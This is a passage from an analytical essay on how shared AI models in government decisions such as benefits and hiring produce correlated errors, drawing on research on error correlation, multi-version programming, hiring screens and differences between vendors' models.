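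Discretion can also make outcomes worse. Posner and Saran themselves discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many considered other things as well. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

A better reason to worry about consistency is that a model may settle an open question in a way nobody chose. Polish law, for example, grants extra support to people who can't meet their "basic life needs" without help. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two professions rated people's functioning about equally,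 but psychologists granted support in about 5.4 of their ten cases, compared with 3.7 for physicians.

Interviews suggested that this was because most physicians took "basic needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models granted support about as often as the physicians did, and most of them defined the phrase in similarly physical terms. The samples were small, and the researchers gave the models no guidance on how to read the phrase, so a different prompt might have changed the result. Polish assessment boards include both physicians and psychologists, so an autistic applicant who can dress and cook but can't explain a problem to a stranger has some chance of meeting an assessor who thinks that difficulty matters. If every board relied on a model that read the phrase narrowly, that chance would be much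 smaller.

Applying one reading to everyone isn't unfair in itself. A supreme court does it whenever it settles a dispute between lower courts. But the court hears both sides first and publishes its reasons, and a legislature that disagrees can change the law. Posner wants people to keep making close calls for a related reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

An agency could get some of the same benefits by deciding what "basic life needs" means, publishing its definition and putting it in the prompt. The model would then apply a choice that somebody had made and could defend. But the agency would first have to realise that the phrase has two reasonable readings, which is more likely while its physicians and psychologists still disagree about real cases.

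## How shared judgment changes the number and spread of errors

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong on average. That is 5,000 mistakes a year, whether hundreds of officials decide the claims or copies of one model do. But with a shared model, the number in a single year can be much further from that average, and the mistakes are more likely to affect the same people.

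### Why shared mistakes don't average out

Let *N* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong, and *ρ* (rho) the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If *ρ* is 0, a mistake in one claim tells you nothing about the next. If it is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together. The variance of the total number of mistakes, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

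$$\text{variance} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this formula for groups of AI systems that vote on an answer. The part outside the square brackets is the variance if errors were independent. The part inside accounts for pairs of decisions whose errors tend to coincide, since each such pair adds to the variance. With 100,000 claims there are about 5 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation greatly increases the variance.

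| Correlation *ρ* | Average mistakes | Standard deviation | Chance that a second decision is wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 69 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 690 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 6,900 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 21,800 | 100% |

If errors were independent, the total number of errors would nearly always be between 4,800 and 5,200. With a correlation of 1, the agency would have a 95% chance of making no errors and a 5% chance of getting every claim wrong.

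In the case in between, the spread of yearly totals is lopsided because a total can't fall below zero. One way to model it is to have all the decisions share an error rate that is drawn each year from a beta distribution with an average of 5%. At a correlation of 0.1, half of all years would have fewer than about 2,200 mistakes, and about one year in twenty would have more than 20,000. A manager who had seen only a few ordinary years would think the system was much more accurate than it is.

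The formula uses a single correlation for every pair of claims, but real flaws affect some types of claim and not others. Suppose the 100,000 claims fall into 1,000 types of 100 claims each, and the model has a separate 5% chance of getting each type entirely wrong. Few pairs of claims are of the same type, so the average correlation is only about 0.001. The yearly total of errors would vary by a few hundred, which the agency's budget could easily absorb. But if the model got clustered seizures wrong, all 100 of those claimants would get the wrong answer.

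Larger correlations need a cause that affects many types of claim at once, such as a new model version or a badly worded instruction. If the model, the rules and the claimants all stay the same, a model that got 5% of claims wrong last year will probably get about 5% wrong this year. A very bad year is therefore most likely when an agency first adopts a model or changes something.

The correlations in the table are illustrative, not measured. The shift in disability judges' approval rates after new training suggests that human officials' errors are probably correlated too. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of the number of errors to about 2,200.

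### Why a very bad year costs more

Suppose the agency's appeals office can correct 6,000 wrong decisions a year, and everyone who gets a wrong decision appeals. If errors are independent, the office can correct practically all of them. If each year's decisions are either all right or all wrong, the office has no errors to correct in nineteen years out of twenty, but in the twentieth it leaves 94,000 uncorrected, an average of 4,700 a year. At a correlation of 0.1, the beta model gives an average of about 2,100 uncorrected errors a year. The agency makes the same number of errors on average in all three cases, but the office corrects far fewer of them when they are concentrated in a few years.

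Money and staff have similar limits. An agency can cover back pay for a few hundred people from its ordinary budget, but may need a special appropriation for 20,000. If the mistakes were overpayments, it would have to recover them from thousands of households that have probably spent the money. The effect on public trust is harder to measure, but people seem to tolerate scattered mistakes in a large system and would probably be less forgiving if everyone with the same illness were refused in the same month.

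One advantage of shared mistakes is that a single remedy can correct them. Once the agency knows that its model misreads clustered seizures, it can fix the prompt and rerun every affected claim, whereas it has to find 5,000 unrelated mistakes by officials one at a time. A sudden jump to 20,000 mistakes should also be easier to notice. The harm from a shared mistake therefore depends a lot on how long it goes unnoticed.

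A model might also make fewer mistakes than officials. If it halved the error rate to 2.5% but its errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average would fall to 2,500 mistakes a year, with a standard deviation of about 4,900. In the beta model, the total would still exceed the appeals office's limit of 6,000 in about 13% of years. That could easily be a good trade-off for an agency that can hire extra appeals staff quickly, and a bad one for an agency that already has a backlog.

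### How much a second opinion is worth

Correlation also reduces the value of asking several people, or several models, about the same case. If *n* judges give opinions whose errors have correlation *ρ*, the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.1, ten judges are worth about five independent ones, and a hundred are worth about nine. The effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is ten here, no matter how many judges are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this measure to a panel of nine AI models that graded other models' answers, and found it was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

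The usual argument for asking more people is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes voters are equally competent, vote independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

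With three independent voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If three independent voters are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. In the beta model, the majority's error rate rises to 1.9% at a correlation of 0.1 and 4.3% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, it is 5%, because three identical voters are no better than one. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that in this model the majority's accuracy falls steadily as correlation rises. It also reports that three language models' votes on trading decisions had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent votes.

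The same reasoning applies to review and appeal. If copies of one model handle every stage, the claimant gets little more than one opinion.

Independence helps, however, only if the typical judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose most officials average a claimant's good and bad weeks, so that each has a 30% chance of deciding a clustered-seizure claim correctly. A majority of three independent officials would then be right 22% of the time, which is worse than asking one. A misunderstanding common among humans can lead a panel to the wrong decision, just as a model's flaw can.

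Shared evidence can also mislead everyone. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's assumption of independent votes is too strong for courtrooms and many expert panels, because the evidence all jurors see is a common cause of their votes. If a seizure diary is missing from the evidence, its absence could mislead ten different models as easily as ten officials.

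### Independent programmers with the same bugs

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up. An aircraft with three copies of a critical part can survive the loss of one or two, but not a vibration that breaks all three. A failure of this kind caused a crash in the 1980s.

Software designers hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write the same program and letting the finished programs vote. They expected that programs written independently would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed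 to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many tests as if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

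Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had debugged the specification carefully and didn't think it was to blame. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong. Benefit rules probably have harder parts too, such as the clause about a "typical month".

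Voting can still be useful when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in place of the students. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

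Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program had failed 10,469 times, but the worst trio failed only 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes things worse

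*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that organisations all using the same algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each organisation's own staff and nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets the evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm has already hired that person.

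The proof needs two conditions. To state one of them, take two independent and equally accurate rankings, π and σ. Write π₁ and π₂ for the true value of the candidates that π ranks first and second, and σ₁ for the value of σ's first choice. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1-\pi_2 \mid \pi_1\neq\sigma_1] > 0$$

One condition is that a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another equally accurate ranking prefers someone else. The other is that a firm does better when a competitor that hires first uses a less accurate ranking, because that competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

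If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use, whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that wants to hire two people. After its first hire, the committee would do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up from its original list.

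The loss in their examples is small. In one it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each gets a value of about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some assumptions about how rankings go wrong make sharing harmless, and others can even make it helpful. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a more general version and prove that when organisations choose for themselves, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. (This is a different Kleinberg.)

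The theorem could apply to government bodies that choose from a common pool, such as two research councils that receive many of the same grant proposals. If both councils used the same model, the second would fund the first's runners-up, and a good proposal that the model underrated might get no funding from either. But a benefits office doesn't select the best claimants, and approving one claim doesn't stop it from approving another. So Kleinberg and Raghavan's result gives no reason to think that a more accurate shared model would make benefit decisions worse.

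### Which defences of monoculture apply to government

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), deals mostly with hiring, and some of its arguments depend on features of hiring that government decisions don't have.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing a hiring algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or not. They are replying to the best-known worry, that if all employers use one algorithm, a person it rates poorly will never get a job. A candidate whom one firm turns down may well be the best one left when the next firm hires. They also argue that a minority group isn't protected just because 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to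 share a bias against it. A candidate can miss out even if every algorithm ranks her second, since at each firm somebody else may come first.

This works for government decisions with a fixed number of winners, such as places in social housing or visas under an annual cap, but not for entitlements. A disability benefit goes to everyone who meets the test, so one claimant doesn't push out another, and the number of awards can change with the quality of the decisions. Hedden and Raghavan briefly consider a similar case, in which firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They accept that separate algorithms would then get more people into work, but set the case aside because it assumes that there are more jobs. A benefits office, however, can make more awards. They also concede that a shared algorithm could give one actor every film award, since nothing limits how many a person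 can win. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

Suppose a group of disabled people each qualify for four kinds of support from four agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the agencies' errors are independent, 34% of the group will get at least one wrong refusal, but only one person in 10,000 will get four. If all four agencies share the same flaw and so refuse the same people, 10% will get nothing and the other 90% will get everything they are owed. The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw concentrates them on fewer people, who are each harmed much more. Losing your last source of support is presumably worse than losing one of four, so for most entitlements the concentrated pattern is probably worse.

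Separate decisions also give people who don't qualify more chances to be approved. Someone who should fail the test might eventually find a lenient office, which a shared model would largely prevent. An agency that cares mainly about wrongful payments therefore has more reason to want a single model than an agency that cares mainly about wrongful refusals.

Hedden and Raghavan's other main defence is competition. If a shared algorithm overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by finding and hiring them, so employers have a reason to look for information the algorithm lacks. But a claimant whom the state wrongly refuses can't take her claim to a rival state, and the agency that refused her saves money by not correcting the mistake. Appeals, auditors and journalists help correct such mistakes, as rivals do in a market, though usually only after somebody has complained. AI vendors compete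 for government contracts, but their customer is the agency, so a vendor whose model makes fewer wrongful refusals will win business only if agencies measure them and care about them.

Some of their arguments apply to government. They point out that people also share prejudices, such as hiring managers' preference for attractive candidates, and that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove because there is only one place to look.

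They also question whether people are better off with an intermediate chance of success than with a certain yes or no. Their doubts seem even stronger for entitlements than for jobs, because someone who qualifies for a benefit is owed the benefit, not a 60% chance of it, and someone who doesn't qualify isn't owed a chance.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning. If people repeatedly choose between two options by picking the one with the better record so far, and they all see the same record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. They then collect no more evidence about it. Several groups with separate records are more likely to discover the truth between them. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave people wrong about which option is better.

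A tax authority could fall into this trap if it audited only the returns its model flagged, since it would learn nothing about fraud in the others. It could avoid the trap by also auditing a few returns at random. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness often solves the problem, and their simulations suggest that an algorithm that pools several others could do better than the separate ones.

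### Rejections at one hiring vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides good field evidence on shared screening. It examines pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk and willingness to trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the client's current employees from other players, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

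On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look at them, but the researchers couldn't see whom the employers hired.

The share of applicants rejected for every position was 10% among those who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these shares with the ones they would expect if rejections were independent, which they calculated by keeping each position's rejection rate but assuming that a different, randomly chosen person applied to each one. The actual share was higher than expected for every number of applications.

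If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people with four applications would have been rejected everywhere, and about one in 6,000 people with ten. In the beta model, producing the 10% figure for four applications would take a correlation of roughly 0.2 between an applicant's results. The 4% figure for ten applications is less certain because only 522 people made that many, and 4% of them is about 21 people.

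Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, but very few applicants applied to two employers that shared a model. The company did, however, reuse each applicant's game results for every application made within 330 days. Shared information may therefore explain as much of the correlation as shared models do. Agencies could create the same problem if they ran different models but relied on a single AI-written summary of each claimant's file.

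Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large American companies. The baseline predicted that 33.3% of fictional applicants with four applications would hear back from nobody, and 28.9% did. Across the whole dataset, the differences from the baseline were small enough that they could be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, concludes that market concentration matters.

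That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who never shared software would tend to reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't tell how much of the correlation came from shared mistakes and how much from accurate judgments. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in a *Q&A* interview with Smith (2026) that "there is no causal evidence in our paper."

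The study's findings on race don't depend on that comparison. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants'. The ratio of those rates is 0.9, and American regulators may start to investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published only combined figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

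Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Someone who needs a disability benefit usually has only one agency to apply to, so they can't reduce their risk by applying elsewhere.

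## Whether models from different vendors fail independently

The pymetrics data came from a single company, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a government bought its models from several, as American agencies can already do. If models from different vendors made unrelated mistakes, a second model would catch most of the first one's errors, and a claimant whom one agency wrongly refused would have a good chance at the next. Companies train their models separately, but that may not be enough to make the mistakes unrelated. Knight and Leveson's students also wrote their programs separately, and many of those programs failed on the same inputs.

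### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

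The 60% figure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. Random picking is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose every model that misses a Helm question has a 75% chance of choosing the most tempting wrong option, independently of the other models. Two models that both miss it would then choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, even with nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

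On Hugging Face, two models matched 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. So two very good models from rival companies tended to share more of their wrong answers than two average models from one company. One possible reason is that good models mostly miss questions with an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. This is a problem for governments, which presumably want to buy the best models, although better models also make fewer mistakes to share.

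A few pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought both would have had two vendors whose models made almost all the same mistakes on those questions.

Using different models can still exclude far fewer people than using copies of one. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers all used one model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Random ranking would have left only 0.3% without an interview, but some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.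 *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, also found that models are similar but rarely leave a person with no way to get a different decision.

### Forecasts and grades

Forecasting is a bit closer to government work than multiple-choice exams are, since officials often have to judge what is likely to happen. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. This barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

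By the formula for effective opinions, three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with earlier research on human forecasters, which typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison may overstate the difference. Two people who answered 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would surprise them equally, so some of the 0.77 probably reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict. But many of the misses were avoidable. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, and all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

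Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users were too confident about roughly the same topics on which the models overestimated, and their average error for technology was almost exactly the same as the models'. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. This is tentative because the comparison covers only five topics, but if it's right, human reviewers will sometimes share the bias of the model they are checking.

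Grading against a rubric is closer still to what a benefits assessor does. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that grade texts by giving a probability for each permitted mark and write no explanation. They took 84 grades on which Jev was confident but disagreed with human raters, and checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had graded the same texts. Of those 252 grades, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's error. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would have matched, after allowing for each model's tendency to mark too low or too high. The three models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors.

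Some of these errors may have been reasonable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on texts whose raters disagreed with each other. Still, an agency couldn't have found the disputed grades by asking another vendor's model, because nearly all the answers would have agreed with Jev's. More expensive models from the three vendors repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often.

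Products from different companies can also be related. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model from Alibaba, and its released training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the data. The companies behind Jev and the three language models don't disclose what they trained on, so Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't tell how much of the overlap came from shared training data.

### How much a second vendor adds

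These studies show overlap between vendors, but a government deciding whether to pay for a second one needs to know how much less its models overlap than two from the same vendor would. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their errors:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 models with published weights from five families (each a developer's series of related models). They mostly judged whether a model treated a claim as true by reading its internal activity, not its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With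 another way of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain was so small. If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their correlation is 0.36, they are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 brings it down to 6.8%. An agency would therefore gain little by choosing a less accurate second model just because it came from a different company.

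Larger and newer models are also only slightly less correlated across families than within them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families on a mix of standard tests. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Using different models instead of copies of one model makes more difference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models, and family made no detectable difference. Even at 0.59, 30 answers were worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

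Even with many vendors, every model gets some of the same questions wrong. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The expected share, based on correlations between pairs of models, was 2.3%. Voting could not have produced a right answer to those 17, because no model had one. Seventeen is a small number, and a few may be mistakes in the answer key. But in a separate test with graduate-level science questions that required written answers, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions.

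Some pairs of models seem to fail separately. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that eight of the models had an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12. But in Spiro's results, Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. A government can't assume that two vendors' models will be independent on one kind of work because they were nearly independent on another.

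### How much agreement is too much

All of these comparisons depend on how often independent models would agree. Suppose two models each decide the same 1,000 benefit claims. On 800 easy claims, both are always right. On the other 200, the evidence is so unclear that each model's decision is effectively a separate coin toss. Each model then gets about 100 claims wrong, an error rate of 10%. From the error rates alone, we would expect them to be wrong together on 10 claims (10% of 10%), but they are wrong together on about 50, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. This happens even though the models have no flaw in common and, on any hard claim, one model's mistake doesn't change the chance that the other will make it too.

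In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this objection to earlier studies, including Kim and colleagues', which Nikhil Garg also worked on. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how often models should agree. Once they accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement on Helm shrank greatly, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than predicted.

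However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it can count a shared failure as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be alike, the excess agreement also nearly vanished, because the method had treated whatever those models all missed as hard. The agreement reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models that got some of those questions right. If every model on the market averaged good and bad weeks, the method would treat claims from people with clustered seizures as hard too.

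Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty and model ability can explain away any amount of agreement between models, but they don't rule out monoculture. On Hugging Face, which has a wider range of developers than HELM, the models still fell into clusters that seemed to follow who made them and how. For HELM, the researchers can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the data can't reveal the similarity.

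*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* got around this problem by measuring difficulty without using the models. It used short reasoning questions, each answered by 100 people, and counted a question as hard if those people disagreed about it. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the accuracy of its panel of nine models and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, and the models to 2.2 to 2.5.

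The human figure probably makes people look better than they are, because the correct answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct. It is still a more useful comparison for a government than perfect independence, because the alternative to several models is usually several officials. If officials also guess at random on the 200 hard claims, their mistakes will coincide as often as the models' do, and replacing them with models from two vendors will lose no independence.

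The cause of the overlap still affects how useful a second model is. In the example with 1,000 claims, a second model disagrees with about half of the first one's 100 errors, so an official who checked every disagreement could find about 50 of them. A copy of the first model that made identical mistakes would reveal none, and a model whose errors were independent of the first one's would reveal 90.

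### Where vendors disagree sharply

Models from different vendors can give very different answers to questions that depend on values. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about whether to break a contract. In each case, the client had a more profitable offer elsewhere and could fully compensate the other party. Some legal theorists think breaking the contract is fine in this situation because a contract gives each party a choice between performing and paying compensation, while others think it is wrong because a contract is a promise.

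In a study that asked models whether to break a contract, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, while Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly worked out that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, according to Rizner's summary of the study, so arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. If a government department asked for advice on 1,000 cases like these, GPT-5 would advise breaking the contract in all of them and Claude in about 39.

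The models also responded differently to the same instruction. When Rizner and Krzus told them to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 advised breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised it 21.0 points less often, and GPT-5's rate didn't change. A central office that sent one standard prompt to every agency could therefore push agencies that use different vendors in opposite directions.

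Models can differ even about what a document is for. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had several chatbots score AI policies on how far each concerned national security, safety, civil rights, antitrust and economic resilience. One policy was a Biden-era rule on which countries could buy advanced American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a national security document when asked simply what it was about. With a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok's answer was still mainly about export controls.

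The pattern held across 91 policies and another 883 documents. Grok typically put more than 70% of the weight on a single purpose, whereas ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several. Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the difference comes from training, the vendors' system prompts or something else, and they warn that an update could change it. The results also don't show that Grok was wrong. A rule on exports arguably is mainly about exports, and the working paper behind the article, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), compares the chatbots with a model the researchers had calibrated to their own rubrics. But an official who relied on Grok's summary to decide which departments to consult might well leave out the one responsible for cybersecurity.

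Political leanings also vary between models. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) cites *Washington Post* tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to answer policy questions neutrally at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers to the vast majority of the questions.

### Shared blind spots and different policies

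A plausible explanation for both sets of findings is that vendors train on much of the same public text, which gives their models similar knowledge and gaps, but make their own choices about how a model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each publish a document describing the conduct they want, and Frazier and Reddie point out that the two differ in important ways. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, and models can also give similar answers to questions that are largely about values. In the Polish experiment on disability support, most of the seven models read "basic life needs" in the same narrow way.

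If the explanation is roughly right, a government that buys from several vendors will find that their models share more factual mistakes than it would like, and may apply policy less consistently than it wants. Suppose every vendor's model lacks the information that clustered seizures can leave someone unable to be alone for a fortnight afterwards. The benefits office and the travel-pass office will both underestimate the man's condition, whichever models they use. If the models all have this information but differ on whether "a typical month" should take account of his worst weeks, he might get the benefit from one office and a refusal from the other under the same wording. On a platform that offers several models, an official could ask each one and keep the answer she prefers.

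Replacing a vendor would change the policy for everyone at once. An agency might switch because the new model is cheaper or the old contract has ended, and a claimant could then lose his benefit at the next review although neither the law nor his health has changed. Agencies usually replace officials gradually, and the new officials disagree among themselves. Rewriting guidance at least requires someone to decide to change it, whereas a change of vendor might appear in the public record only as a purchase.

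Giving the new model the old prompt wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The chatbots in Carvão and colleagues' study differed only after they had been given identical checklists. A prompt that stated exactly how to treat the worst weeks would probably work better than a general instruction such as "act as the client's attorney", but the agency would have to know that the models disagreed about those weeks. Frazier and Reddie report that American agencies have no standard way to test for such differences before they buy. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss them. On the contract problem, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would both have scored perfectly on a test that checked only the $2,001 calculation.

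## Automated government systems that repeated one error across thousands of people

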